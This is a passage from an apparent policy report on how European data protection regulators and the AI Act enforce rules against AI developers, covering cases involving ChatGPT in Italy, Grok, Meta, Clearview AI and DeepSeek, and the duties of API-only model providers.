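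Waldman's account seems right about the companies' first response, but less so about what happened once a regulator read the documents closely or tested a screen. Regulators did this for few companies, though, and usually years later. Platforms changed within months when outsiders could easily check the result and delay was costly, as with Google's cookie button. They litigated when the change threatened a large part of their business, and the practice mostly survived.

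### Which AI Act duties resemble which kind of change

| Kind of change | Duties on general-purpose model developers | How outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and notices | Technical documentation, information for downstream providers, summary of training content, notice that a model may pose systemic risk | The training summary is public; the AI Office can demand the rest |
| Product design | Tools that respect copyright opt-outs, safeguards against misuse, protection of the model against theft | Website owners can watch for crawlers; evaluators can test safeguards |
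| Business practice | Reducing systemic risk where that means delaying, limiting or withdrawing a model | Mostly through internal records and access to the model |

Most of the duties that apply to every model developer are in the first row. Judging by the GDPR's record, developers will produce the required documents fairly quickly, and the quality will depend on whether anyone reads them. The training summary may be as vague as Meta's descriptions of its tracking, because developers have commercial and legal reasons to reveal little about their data.

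Like the GDPR's risk assessments, the duty to assess systemic risk requires a document but can also affect what a developer does, because an honest assessment may show that a model needs stronger safeguards or should not be released yet. If EU courts follow the reasoning in the TikTok case, the AI Office could act against a developer for an inadequate assessment without first proving that the model is dangerous. That would help the office considerably, since the developer knows far more about the model than the office does.

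Design duties should work best where the AI Office can state a specific test, as the CNIL did with its one-click rule. A requirement for "adequate" cybersecurity is much less specific. A requirement that a model refuse a defined set of dangerous requests would be closer to the CNIL's rule, and evaluators could repeat the test on each new version.

An order to restrict or withdraw a leading model would be the closest equivalent to the suspension order against TikTok. The developer would probably claim large losses that no court could later repair, and offer new safeguards while the case was pending.

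## What happened when data protection regulators acted against AI developers?

Regulators have several times got AI developers to change their practices in Europe within days or weeks, by banning a service, going to court or objecting before a launch. Full inquiries have been much slower. Italy's inquiry into ChatGPT ended in a fine, which a court then annulled. The quick changes were limited, as companies postponed products, added notices and opt-outs, or gave up some training data, but kept the models they had already trained.

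### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a bug exposed some users' data. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there within about a day.

OpenAI's managers met the Garante on 5 April. Over the next two days the company offered to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift its ban, according to the regulator's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban and gave OpenAI a list of measures to carry out. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, four weeks after the ban.

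To get its product back, OpenAI published a privacy notice within those weeks, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and added an age check, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) recounts. The age check relied only on users stating their own age. OpenAI was also supposed to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. The product's return did not depend on the campaign, and the Garante later found that OpenAI had not run it.

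### The €15 million fine and its annulment

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. It sent OpenAI formal allegations on 26 January 2024 and fined it €15 million on 2 November, 19 months after the ban. According to the judgment of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the Rome court that heard OpenAI's challenge, the regulator had found that OpenAI:

- did not notify it of the March 2023 breach;
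- could not show that it had chosen a legal basis for training before it began using personal data;
- told people too little about how it used their data;
- had no system for verifying users' ages;
- did not run the information campaign.

The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. AP's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported that OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" and said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned.

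In March 2025 the Rome court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full amount. The money was therefore secure during the case, unlike in an Irish appeal. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled both the fine and the campaign order.

The reason was the one-stop-shop. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban, and the Irish Commission recognised it as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before that date, and it had sent Ireland its files on those that were continuing. The judge, Damiana Colla, found no legal basis for this distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a case moves to the new lead authority if the first regulator has not reached a final decision.

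The court therefore never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law, as the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stress in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). The Garante could have avoided this problem by issuing a final decision in the ten and a half months between the ban and the Irish recognition. A regulator that investigates slowly can lose its case if the company opens an office elsewhere in the meantime. The AI Act's rules for AI models avoid this risk because they have a single enforcer.

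Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023. By March 2026 none had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. The Forum suggests that several of the investigations may have been absorbed or frozen because of the Irish subsidiary. Italy fined the developer of another chatbot, Replika, €5 million.

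### X, Grok and users' posts

In July 2024, users of X noticed a default setting that let the company train its chatbot, Grok, on their public posts. In early August, the Irish Commission asked the High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' posts. It acted under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act, which lets the regulator seek an urgent court order without first finishing an inquiry. This was the first time it had used the section, according to William Fry's *Firm but fair DPC publishes 2024 annual report*.

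X agreed on 8 August to suspend the processing. On 4 September it made the commitment permanent, and the case ended. The regulator got what it asked for within a month, and the court never ruled on whether the training was lawful.

The permanent commitment covered only "specified personal data", in William Fry's words, which meant public posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. It did not settle whether X could train on other posts, and in April 2025 the Irish Commission opened a full inquiry into that question.

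A second inquiry followed in February 2026, a month after users discovered that Grok could turn ordinary photos into sexualised images of real people without their consent, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026). The European Commission is also investigating Grok, under the Digital Services Act. The new Irish inquiry brought the number of active large-scale investigations into X to five, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech*.

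### AI agents and private messages

The Irish Commission returned to quicker methods in November 2026, over an AI agent called Grok Bot. An agent can act in a user's other accounts, so it may read messages from people who have not agreed to this. X had been training its models on information about such people. The regulator asked X to stop, and X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

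On 4 December the regulator announced that several other companies had intended to train models on data that their agents and similar tools took from private messages, and that they had now promised not to. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) says its talks with these companies took place in "recent weeks" and calls such training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR.

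This may be the most valuable of the quick results, because it covers very sensitive data and, for companies that were still planning to train, came before any training. But it is hard to evaluate, because the statement does not name the companies and a promise to a regulator is weaker than an order. The regulator says it will check that the companies keep their promises and take further action if necessary.

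### Two postponed launches

Google opened its chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini, to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and planned an EU launch for mid-June. It postponed that launch after the Irish Commission objected that it had not received the risk assessment or enough other information. Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July, about four weeks late, and gave users more information and more control over their data. It also agreed to send the regulator a review after three months.

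Meta's delay was much longer. In May 2024 it began telling European users that from 26 June it would train its models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Campaigners filed complaints in eleven countries. On 14 June, after talks with the Irish Commission, Meta paused the plan. It called the outcome "a step backwards for European innovation" and said it could not launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe for the time being, because the product would be second-rate without local data.

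Meta launched the assistant in Europe in March 2025 without having trained it on European users' data. The regulator had objected to training on that data, so Meta seems to have had more choice about the launch than it suggested at the time.

During the pause, the Irish Commission asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI models, and the Board adopted one in December 2024. Meta began training on Europeans' posts on 27 May 2025, after a German court had refused to stop it. By then Meta had improved its notices and objection form, and added measures to remove identifying details from the data and to filter the model's output.

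The regulator obtained better safeguards, but Meta still trained on public posts, and users still had to object if they wanted to be left out. The Cross-Border Data Forum's conclusion that Meta resumed under conditions that "bore little resemblance to its original proposal" is therefore true of the safeguards but overstates how much the plan as a whole changed.

### The Irish Commission's account of its own work

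Most such talks never become public. The main source on them is the Irish Data Protection Commission's own study of its AI supervision, published on 25 September 2026. The Commission (2026) reports that its supervision staff dealt with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, from companies including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X.

Supervision is voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. It is meant to find problems before a product reaches the European market. The regulator reads a company's plans and risk assessments, recommends changes, and can urge the company to delay the launch.

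This work has grown quickly. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that by May 2026 AI accounted for 25% of the Irish Commission's dealings with companies, and generative AI for 79% of that share. Across all subjects, the regulator had 1,222 supervision engagements in 2025, 498 of them involving multinational technology companies, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*.

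Most of the AI engagements led to recommendations. By June 2025, the Data Protection Commission had made 97 recommendations for changes before processing began, according to its *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025). The recipients included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Transparency, or what companies told people, seems to have been the most common problem. It was an issue in 72% of the supervision unit's decisions (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Some companies thought they had good reason to say little, for example because fraudsters who knew how a detection tool worked could evade it. The regulator told companies that explaining a practice afterwards does not excuse failing to explain it beforehand.

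It is much less clear how often companies followed the advice. When the regulator announced the study, it claimed "significant improvements" in areas such as transparency and the protection of children, but did not say how often companies adopted its recommendations. In the award entry, it wrote that "numerous companies" had made improvements, but did not say how many.

There are other reasons for caution about these claims:

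- The regulator is assessing its own success, and in one case it was doing so to win a prize.
- A company's original plan is usually secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much the talks changed. Meta's case is an exception because Meta had announced its plan.
- A company might have made some of the changes without being asked.
- A regulator that has helped to shape a product may find it awkward to punish the company for that product later.

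The award entry also overstates at least one result. It lists "obtaining court orders to cease processing" among the regulator's tools, but the only court case it cites, against X, ended with commitments from the company.

A more convincing account would list each recommendation, whether the company adopted it before launch, and who checked that it had. Some of this would have to stay confidential, but the regulator could publish totals without revealing any company's product plans.

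Britain's regulator has used a similar approach. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ten leading AI companies promised in October 2026 to improve their data protection after the regulator called for evidence. It is too early to know what those promises will change.

### Fast and slow tools compared

| Case | Tool | Time to effect | Result |
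|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy (2023) | Urgent ban | One day to withdrawal, four weeks to return | Privacy notice, training opt-out, basic age check |
| Bard (2023) | Pre-launch talks | Launch four weeks late | More information and controls for users |
| Meta's AI training (2024) | Pre-launch talks | Three weeks from Meta's first notices to a pause | Training almost a year late, with more safeguards |
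| Grok and public posts (2024) | Urgent court application | Days to a suspension, four weeks to a permanent commitment | X gave up posts from a three-month period |
| AI agents (2026) | Requests and talks | Weeks | X paused one kind of training; other companies dropped plans to use private messages |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Full inquiry | 19 months to a fine | Annulled 16 months later |
| Google's PaLM 2 model | Full inquiry | Undecided after two years | None so far |
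| Grok and public posts | Full inquiry | Undecided after ten months, in February 2026 | None so far |

The table makes the fast tools look somewhat better than they are. Regulators publicise talks that succeed, and the disputes that reach a full inquiry are often the ones that talks could not settle. An inquiry can also produce a finding that binds the company and guides others, which a quiet agreement cannot. Still, the difference between weeks and years is too large for these biases to explain. Italy's regulator got changes from one company in four weeks with a fast tool, but a full inquiry into the same company left it with no result after three years.

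### Why the fast tools worked

The main reason is that delay hurt the company. Companies usually benefit from each month they can put off a fine, which helps explain why they have challenged 13 of the 15 Irish decisions that The Irish Times counted. But when a chatbot's launch is on hold, its developer loses users to competitors every week. Italy's ban put OpenAI under the same pressure, even though its chatbot had already launched.

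It also helped that regulators objected to a specific practice, such as training on private messages. A company can stop one practice without redesigning its business, and the regulator can tell it exactly what would end the dispute.

However, a narrow question is not enough by itself. The Irish inquiry into Google's PaLM 2 also concerns a narrow question, whether Google should have assessed the risks to people's data before developing the model. But Google had released PaLM 2 more than a year before the inquiry began and was already replacing it with Gemini, so it had little to lose by waiting.

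Regulators did not always need a local subsidiary to act effectively against an AI developer. The Irish Commission could take X to the High Court because X runs its European business through an Irish company. But Italy's ban worked on OpenAI because the company wanted Italian users, even though it was still running ChatGPT from California and no regulator had yet recognised its Irish office. If a company will not cooperate, a ban can only shut it out, as with Italy's continuing ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. OpenAI's Irish office later helped the company, since it was the reason the court annulled the fine.

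Acting early may also help a regulator in court. The slow pace of the TikTok inquiry counted against the regulator when a judge paused its order. The Irish Commission went to court over Grok within weeks of the setting being discovered, so X would have struggled to argue that the matter was not urgent.

Frontier developers release new models every few months, so they will often have a launch at stake under the AI Act too. But the AI Office has weaker means of stopping a launch quickly. The Act does not require approval before a release, and it gives the Office no equivalent of Ireland's urgent court application. The nearest substitute is a request to restrict or withdraw the model. The Office's influence over a launch may depend largely on whether developers talk to it beforehand.

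### Were these results only delays and narrow fixes?

Critics can fairly object that the developers gave up little. OpenAI added notices and controls and kept the models that power ChatGPT. X gave up three months of posts. Meta waited a year and then trained on the data it had wanted. None of the three companies had to delete a trained model as a result.

Regulators have a legal basis for going further. In its 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board wrote that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", according to Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement* (2026). If someone can extract people's data from a finished model, the GDPR still applies to the model itself. The Board also said that authorities could order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model. A regulator would have to show that such a drastic step was proportionate, and the developer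 would challenge it.

The quick agreements also left the main legal question without a binding answer. Developers want to rely on legitimate interest to train on personal data, which means people have to object instead of being asked first. The Board accepted that this can be lawful if the company passes a strict test, and the European Commission has proposed writing this into the GDPR. But no regulator has completed a case that shows how a large developer passes or fails, and other developers can learn little from a private agreement with Meta. The Cross-Border Data Forum contrasts the growing body of guidance on AI training with the "near-total absence" of formal enforcement.

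The objection is stronger for existing models than for future ones. Removing one person's data from a trained model is technically difficult, so keeping the data out of training achieves more than a fine several years later. A promise not to train on private messages can also cover every later model. But such a promise is hard to check, because only someone with access to a developer's systems can see what went into a model.

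Delay may also be more useful under the AI Act than it was under the GDPR. A year's pause did little for Facebook users whose posts Meta eventually used. If the concern is that a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, delaying its release by even a few weeks may give evaluators time to find the problem and the developer time to fix it.

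## What happens when a company has no office or money in the EU?

A company with no office or money in the EU can usually ignore a GDPR fine. The clearest example is Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company. EU regulators have fined it about €96 million, and there is no sign that it has paid any of it. Regulators have done better against foreign companies that wanted European users, because those companies could lose access to those users.

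### Clearview AI

Clearview, based in New York, copies photos of faces from public websites and social media, then converts each face into numbers that software can compare. A customer, typically a police force, uploads a photo and gets back similar faces with links to the pages where they appeared. The New York Times revealed the business in January 2020. In May 2021 campaign groups, including Privacy International and the Austrian group noyb, filed complaints in five countries.

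| Country | Decision | Fine | Main orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete data on people in Italy, appoint an EU representative |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.6 million | Stop collecting, delete data on UK residents |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete data on people in Greece |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying | Stop collecting, delete data on people in France within two months |
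| Austria | May 2023 | None | Delete the complainant's data, appoint an EU representative |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | Four orders to end the violations, with penalties of up to €5.1 million |

The Italian, Greek and French fines were each €20 million, the GDPR's fixed maximum for a company of Clearview's size. The French order also carried a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. A daily penalty of the same size had led Google to change its cookie buttons within months, but Clearview sent the CNIL no proof that it had complied.

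Computable (2024) reported that the French and Greek regulators failed to get Clearview to pay. Neither Italy nor the Netherlands appears to have announced a payment. noyb, which is campaigning against the company, says that Clearview ignored the EU decisions and challenged none of them. Clearview's own figures suggest that it carried on, with its collection growing from about 10 billion images when Italy fined it to more than 60 billion by October 2025.

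Clearview argued that the GDPR did not apply to it because it had no place of business or customers in the EU. Its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, called the Dutch decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable", according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). His claim that the decision is unenforceable is stronger than the jurisdiction argument, which is weak because the GDPR also covers companies that only monitor people in the EU.

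Clearview has made concessions in American courts, which can enforce judgments against it. In May 2022 it settled an Illinois lawsuit by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies in the United States. In March 2025 an American judge approved a second settlement, which gave the people in its database a 23% stake in the company because it could not afford a large cash payment. The stake was valued at about $52 million, which implies that the whole company was worth about $225 million. The EU fines came to nearly half of that, so regulators might have struggled to collect them in full even with the help of American courts.

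### The British appeals

Britain is the exception, because Clearview has fought the decision there. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, fined Clearview £7,552,800 (Clifford Chance, 2025) under both the GDPR and the UK GDPR, the near-identical version Britain kept after leaving the EU.

Clearview won the first round in October 2023. The First-tier Tribunal accepted that Clearview's activities fell within the law's territorial reach but held that they fell outside the subject matter it covers (11KBW, *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*). This was because Clearview served only law enforcement and national security agencies outside the UK and EU, and their contractors (DLA Piper, 2025).

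The next court up reversed this on 6 October 2025. The official summary of the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) sets out three findings:

- The exemption for activities outside EU law covers only matters that member states have reserved for themselves. A private company does not get it by selling to foreign governments.
- "Monitoring" people's behaviour includes collecting, sorting and storing their data automatically for possible later use in profiling. No human has to be watching.
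- The law also covers a company whose data processing is related to monitoring by someone else, such as its customers.

The third finding could matter well beyond facial recognition, because a company that only builds a database could come under the GDPR through its customers' use of it. The ruling does not bind EU courts, but it interprets the same words.

The tribunal sent the case back for a decision on whether Clearview had broken the law. Clearview appealed before that decision was made, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Clearview denies monitoring anyone and argues that its work for foreign states is exempt in any case, but the article relies on a summary by Clearview's opponent Privacy International. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*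 (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview also argues that an order to delete data could end its business.

More than four years after the fine, the British court does not appear to have ruled yet on whether the regulator had the power to impose it.

### DeepSeek and Replika

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, became widely known in January 2025, when its chatbot topped the app store rankings. On 28 January Italy's Garante asked the two companies behind the chatbot what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

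By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, but the website still worked and people who had downloaded the app could keep using it. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so other companies could still run the models on their own servers. The Garante was concerned only with the data that DeepSeek itself received.

Germany tried to enforce the law through the app stores. In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending users' data to China or withdraw its app from German stores. DeepSeek did neither, so in June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The act requires platforms to review such reports but lets them decide whether to remove the content. Neither Apple nor Google announced a removal in the following months.

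DeepSeek has been more cooperative with other regulators. It suspended new downloads in South Korea in February 2025 after talks with the country's privacy regulator, and restored them in April after changing how it handled data. In January 2026, Italy's competition authority closed a separate case because DeepSeek had promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can give false answers. Adding a warning is easier than keeping European data out of China, which could require DeepSeek to rebuild part of its service.

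Luka, the San Francisco company behind the companion chatbot Replika, responded better to the Garante. The regulator banned Luka from processing Italian users' data in February 2023, mainly because of the risks to children. That June the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if Luka added age checks and a better privacy notice. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for the original breaches, found that the age checks were still inadequate, and opened a second inquiry into how Luka had trained its model. It is not publicly known whether Luka has paid.

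Like OpenAI, Luka wanted Italian users, so the ban gave it a reason to negotiate. Clearview had no such reason, because it wanted only Europeans' photos, which it could copy from the web without anyone's permission.

### Locatefamily.com and the missing representative

Article 27 of the GDPR requires a company that is subject to the law but has no EU establishment to appoint a representative in writing. The representative must be in a member state where some of the people whose data the company uses live. A company is exempt if it uses data only occasionally and the risk is low. The representative keeps records of the company's data processing and answers questions from regulators and the public. A company that fails to appoint one faces the GDPR's lower tier of fines.

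The best-known fine solely for failing to appoint an EU representative is against Locatefamily.com, a website that publishes people's addresses and phone numbers, often without their knowledge. People in the EU who wanted their details removed had nobody there to contact. In May 2021 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €525,000 and said the company would owe up to €120,000 more if it did not appoint a representative.

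Three years later, the Dutch authority still wanted to know how to collect the fine. That was the key question behind *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR* (Kastlová, 2024), a legal study commissioned by the European Data Protection Board that used Locatefamily.com as its worked example.

Even if a company appoints a representative, regulators cannot make the representative pay the company's fines. A GDPR recital says that representatives "should be subject to enforcement proceedings" if the company breaks the law, but the Board's final guidelines limit their direct liability to their own duties to keep records and give regulators information, as Mondaq explains. Regulators can otherwise pursue the company only through them. In 2021 the High Court in London likewise dismissed a claim seeking to hold a representative responsible for a foreign company's conduct.

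The narrow reading is sensible, since few firms would act as representatives if they could be made to pay the company's fines. But it means a representative gives the regulator an address and some records, and not access to the company's money.

Luxembourg's regulator declined to act at all against an American company with neither an establishment nor a representative in the EU, saying it had "no means of action", according to Fox Rothschild. noyb objected, persuasively, that this would reward companies for breaking the rule requiring a representative. The regulator was probably right that it could not enforce an order in the United States, but Italy and France still issued decisions against Clearview. Such decisions can deter a company's customers even if the company ignores them.

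### Why foreign courts do not collect

Under international law, a state may make rules for some conduct abroad, but it may not enforce them on another state's territory without that state's consent. Kastlová explains that Dutch officials could not inspect a company's office in New York without US consent, even if the company invited them in.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can help with investigations. It has cooperation agreements with the Irish and Dutch regulators, but they are not binding, and the Dutch one covers only conduct that is illegal in both countries.

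A regulator that has already imposed a fine needs an American court to recognise it. Under a long-standing rule, US courts do not enforce another country's fines, taxes or penalties unless a statute or treaty requires them to. Thirty-eight states, including California, Delaware and New York, have adopted a version of the uniform laws on recognising foreign judgments, which explicitly exclude fines.

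In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court asked whether the purpose of a payment, whatever its name, was to punish an offence against the public or to give an injured person a remedy. A GDPR fine is plainly meant to punish. A federal appeals court applied the same rule in 2006, in a dispute over French orders to stop Yahoo showing auctions of Nazi memorabilia to users in France. The court thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that any American court would enforce a French penalty.

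A European Commission fine under the AI Act would almost certainly face the same obstacle, because the treaty rule that makes such fines enforceable applies only inside the EU.

English courts refuse to enforce foreign penalties too, and according to the leading textbook, the rule also covers other foreign public laws. Kastlová found that the rule against enforcing foreign penalties is well established in most countries.

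There are some ways around the rule, but each is narrow:

- **Treaties:** A treaty could require recognition, but the United States has none that covers data protection fines. The 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments would not help even if the country ratified it, because it excludes administrative matters and privacy.
- **Comity:** Courts can recognise a foreign decision out of respect for the other country. Kastlová knew of no case in which an American court had done this for a foreign penalty.
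- **Repayment of costs:** In 2001 an Arizona court enforced a Canadian securities regulator's claim for nearly $500,000 in investigation costs, because the money was not a punishment. Data protection authorities could try the same, though their costs would be far smaller than their fines.
- **Damages:** American courts usually recognise foreign judgments that compensate individuals, so the people affected could sue in Europe and take the judgment to the United States. The company must have had enough connection with the country where they sued, and Kastlová doubts that copying public data from the internet is enough.
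- **The Data Privacy Framework:** The FTC can act against an American company that joined this transfer scheme and broke its promises. It would be enforcing those promises, however, and could not collect a European fine.

Orders to stop an activity or delete data are harder to assess. The law firm Wyrick Robbins, summarising a commentary by the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, writes that American courts are unlikely to enforce these orders because they come from agencies instead of courts, do not award money, and may count as punishment. Kastlová is slightly more hopeful, because American courts have recognised some agency decisions and often recognise judgments that do not involve money. But the American court would choose the remedy itself, and an order to delete published photos could conflict with free speech rights.

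### What regulators can still reach inside the EU

Regulators can put pressure on the people and companies in Europe that a foreign company depends on. They have tried some ways of doing this but hardly used others.

Going through **app stores** has partly worked. DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian stores, but no removal was announced in Germany after Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google. The European Commission is now trying this route against apps that use AI to make sexual images of real people. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that the Commission was already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how these apps reach users when the AI Act's ban took effect. Apple and Google have large European businesses to protect, so they are much easier to pressure than an app's anonymous owner. But removing an app does not affect a website, and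 Clearview sells directly to police forces without needing a public app.

**Hosting and network blocks** are mostly untested in data protection cases. Belgium's data protection authority can have an offending site's .be address suspended under an agreement with the .be registry. The agreement does not help against sites with .com addresses, and a determined user can get around most network blocks. A block would not hurt Clearview, whose customers are outside Europe.

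Blocking **payments** looks promising, although data protection authorities do not seem to have tried it against any of these companies. Card networks have forced fast changes elsewhere. In December 2020, days after Visa and Mastercard stopped handling payments for Pornhub, the site took down millions of videos from unverified users. A regulator could also try to seize money that European customers owe a foreign company, since local law lets it pursue assets in the EU. Neither blocking payments nor seizing them would do much against a free chatbot.

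Regulators have had the clearest success by putting pressure on Clearview's **business customers**. Sweden's data protection authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) in February 2021 for using Clearview. The Dutch authority warned that it is illegal for Dutch organisations to use the service, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA fines US-based facial recognition company for GDPR breach*. Clearview now says it has no EU customers. The pressure closed the European market to Clearview but did not stop it from collecting Europeans' photos. It also left regulators with fewer ways to influence the company.

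**Managers** are the newest target. When the Dutch authority announced its fine against Clearview, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable. According to Biometric Update, he argued that directors are already liable if they know about a violation, could stop it and choose not to. The authority does not appear to have fined any of them. Hoan Ton-That, the chief executive at the time, has since stepped down.

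In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, who could face jail under Austrian law, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Criminal cases have a practical advantage over GDPR fines because the EU and the United States have treaties on mutual assistance in criminal cases but none for the fines. The criminal route has produced no known charges so far, and managers who never travel to Europe may feel little pressure.

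An arrest can change a company's behaviour, though. French police detained Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, at an airport near Paris in August 2024. The following month Telegram said it would give the authorities more information about users suspected of crimes. But the allegations were much graver than a GDPR breach, and included complicity in spreading child abuse images. Durov is also a French citizen and had chosen to fly to France.

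**Future market entry** is a slower form of pressure, because an unpaid fine could become a problem if the company later opened a European office or sold itself to a buyer with European assets. None of the four companies here is known to have paid for that reason, and a fine may become too old to collect before a company has any such plans.

### Quick decisions with little to seize

Clearview had no lead authority, so no regulator had to wait for Ireland or send its draft decision to other regulators. For this reason, the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* labels the decision a "national case".

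Regulators decided their Clearview cases faster than Ireland typically decides its platform cases. Counting from the coordinated complaints of May 2021, Italy took 9 months, Greece 14, France 17 and Austria 24. The median for Ireland's platform cases is 43 months. This comparison makes the system look somewhat faster than it is, because some regulators had begun looking at Clearview before the complaints and the company did little to defend itself.

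The regulators acted quickly but repeated each other's work. Each could protect only people on its own territory, so the authorities investigated the same database separately, and people in most EU countries still have no order that covers them.

A company with an Irish subsidiary has a slower regulator, but that regulator can eventually collect fines from it. A company that wants to do business in Europe for years may find this worthwhile, and OpenAI has already had its Italian fine annulled because of its Irish office. Clearview would gain little from an EU office, because it says it has no customers there and the office would give regulators assets to seize.

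## How far do the AI rules reach a developer that sells only through an API?

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to a developer that sells API access to European customers, even if it has no office in the EU. Enforcing the rules is harder because such a developer, like Clearview under the GDPR, may have nothing in Europe for a regulator to seize. But it usually wants European customers, which Clearview does not.

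A model offered through an API stays on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so either can cut off a customer at any time.

### When API access puts a model on the EU market

Placing a model on the EU market means making it available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list API access as an example, along with access through a cloud service and copying a model onto a customer's computers. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that some models a company uses only internally also count.

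Many Europeans will use a model sold only through an API inside another company's product. If a lab supplies its model to a company in the EU, the lab is the model's provider, and the customer is responsible for the finished product. If a customer outside the EU builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the model enters the EU market with the product. A South Korean lab could therefore become a provider under the AI Act because an American customer launched a translation app in Germany.

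A lab can avoid being treated as the model's provider by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The European Commission then treats the company that brought the product to the EU as the provider. The general rule that the lab is the provider prevents labs from escaping the Act by selling only to companies outside the EU. But the exception lets a lab use a contract clause to shift its duties to a customer.

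A customer can also become a provider by changing the model substantially. The European Commission generally draws the line at a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For a model trained with 10^26 floating-point operations, that would be:

10^26 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25

This is more than three times the amount at which the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk, and far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. If the customer doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk falls to about 3.3 × 10^24. Few customers would reach even that, so responsibility will nearly always stay with the developer.

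### The authorised representative

A developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, in writing, before it places a model on the market there. Friedl (2025) notes that other EU laws, such as the rules on medical devices, contain similar requirements. The representative has four tasks under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*:

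- Check that the developer has written the technical documentation and met its other duties.
- Keep a copy of that documentation for ten years after the model enters the market.
- Give the AI Office, on a reasoned request, the information it needs to verify compliance.
- Cooperate with the AI Office and national authorities when they act on the model, including when it is part of another company's product.

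The law firm Slaughter and May warns that these duties go beyond "simply acting as a mailbox". A GDPR representative mainly keeps records and answers questions, but a representative under the AI Act must also judge whether the developer is obeying the law. If it has reason to believe the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why.

A representative's resignation could give the AI Office a valuable warning about a developer whose offices it cannot inspect. Such resignations will probably be rare, because the representative would lose a client and may know only what that client has chosen to send.

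The Act's open-source exemption covers this duty too, unless the model has systemic risk. An API-only developer keeps its weights private, so it cannot use the exemption.

A developer that appoints no representative breaks the Act. The European Commission can request that it comply under *Article 93*, and can fine it up to the usual 3% cap. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office already expects developers to have appointed a representative. He founded Prighter, which represents model developers in this role, so he has a commercial interest in the rule.

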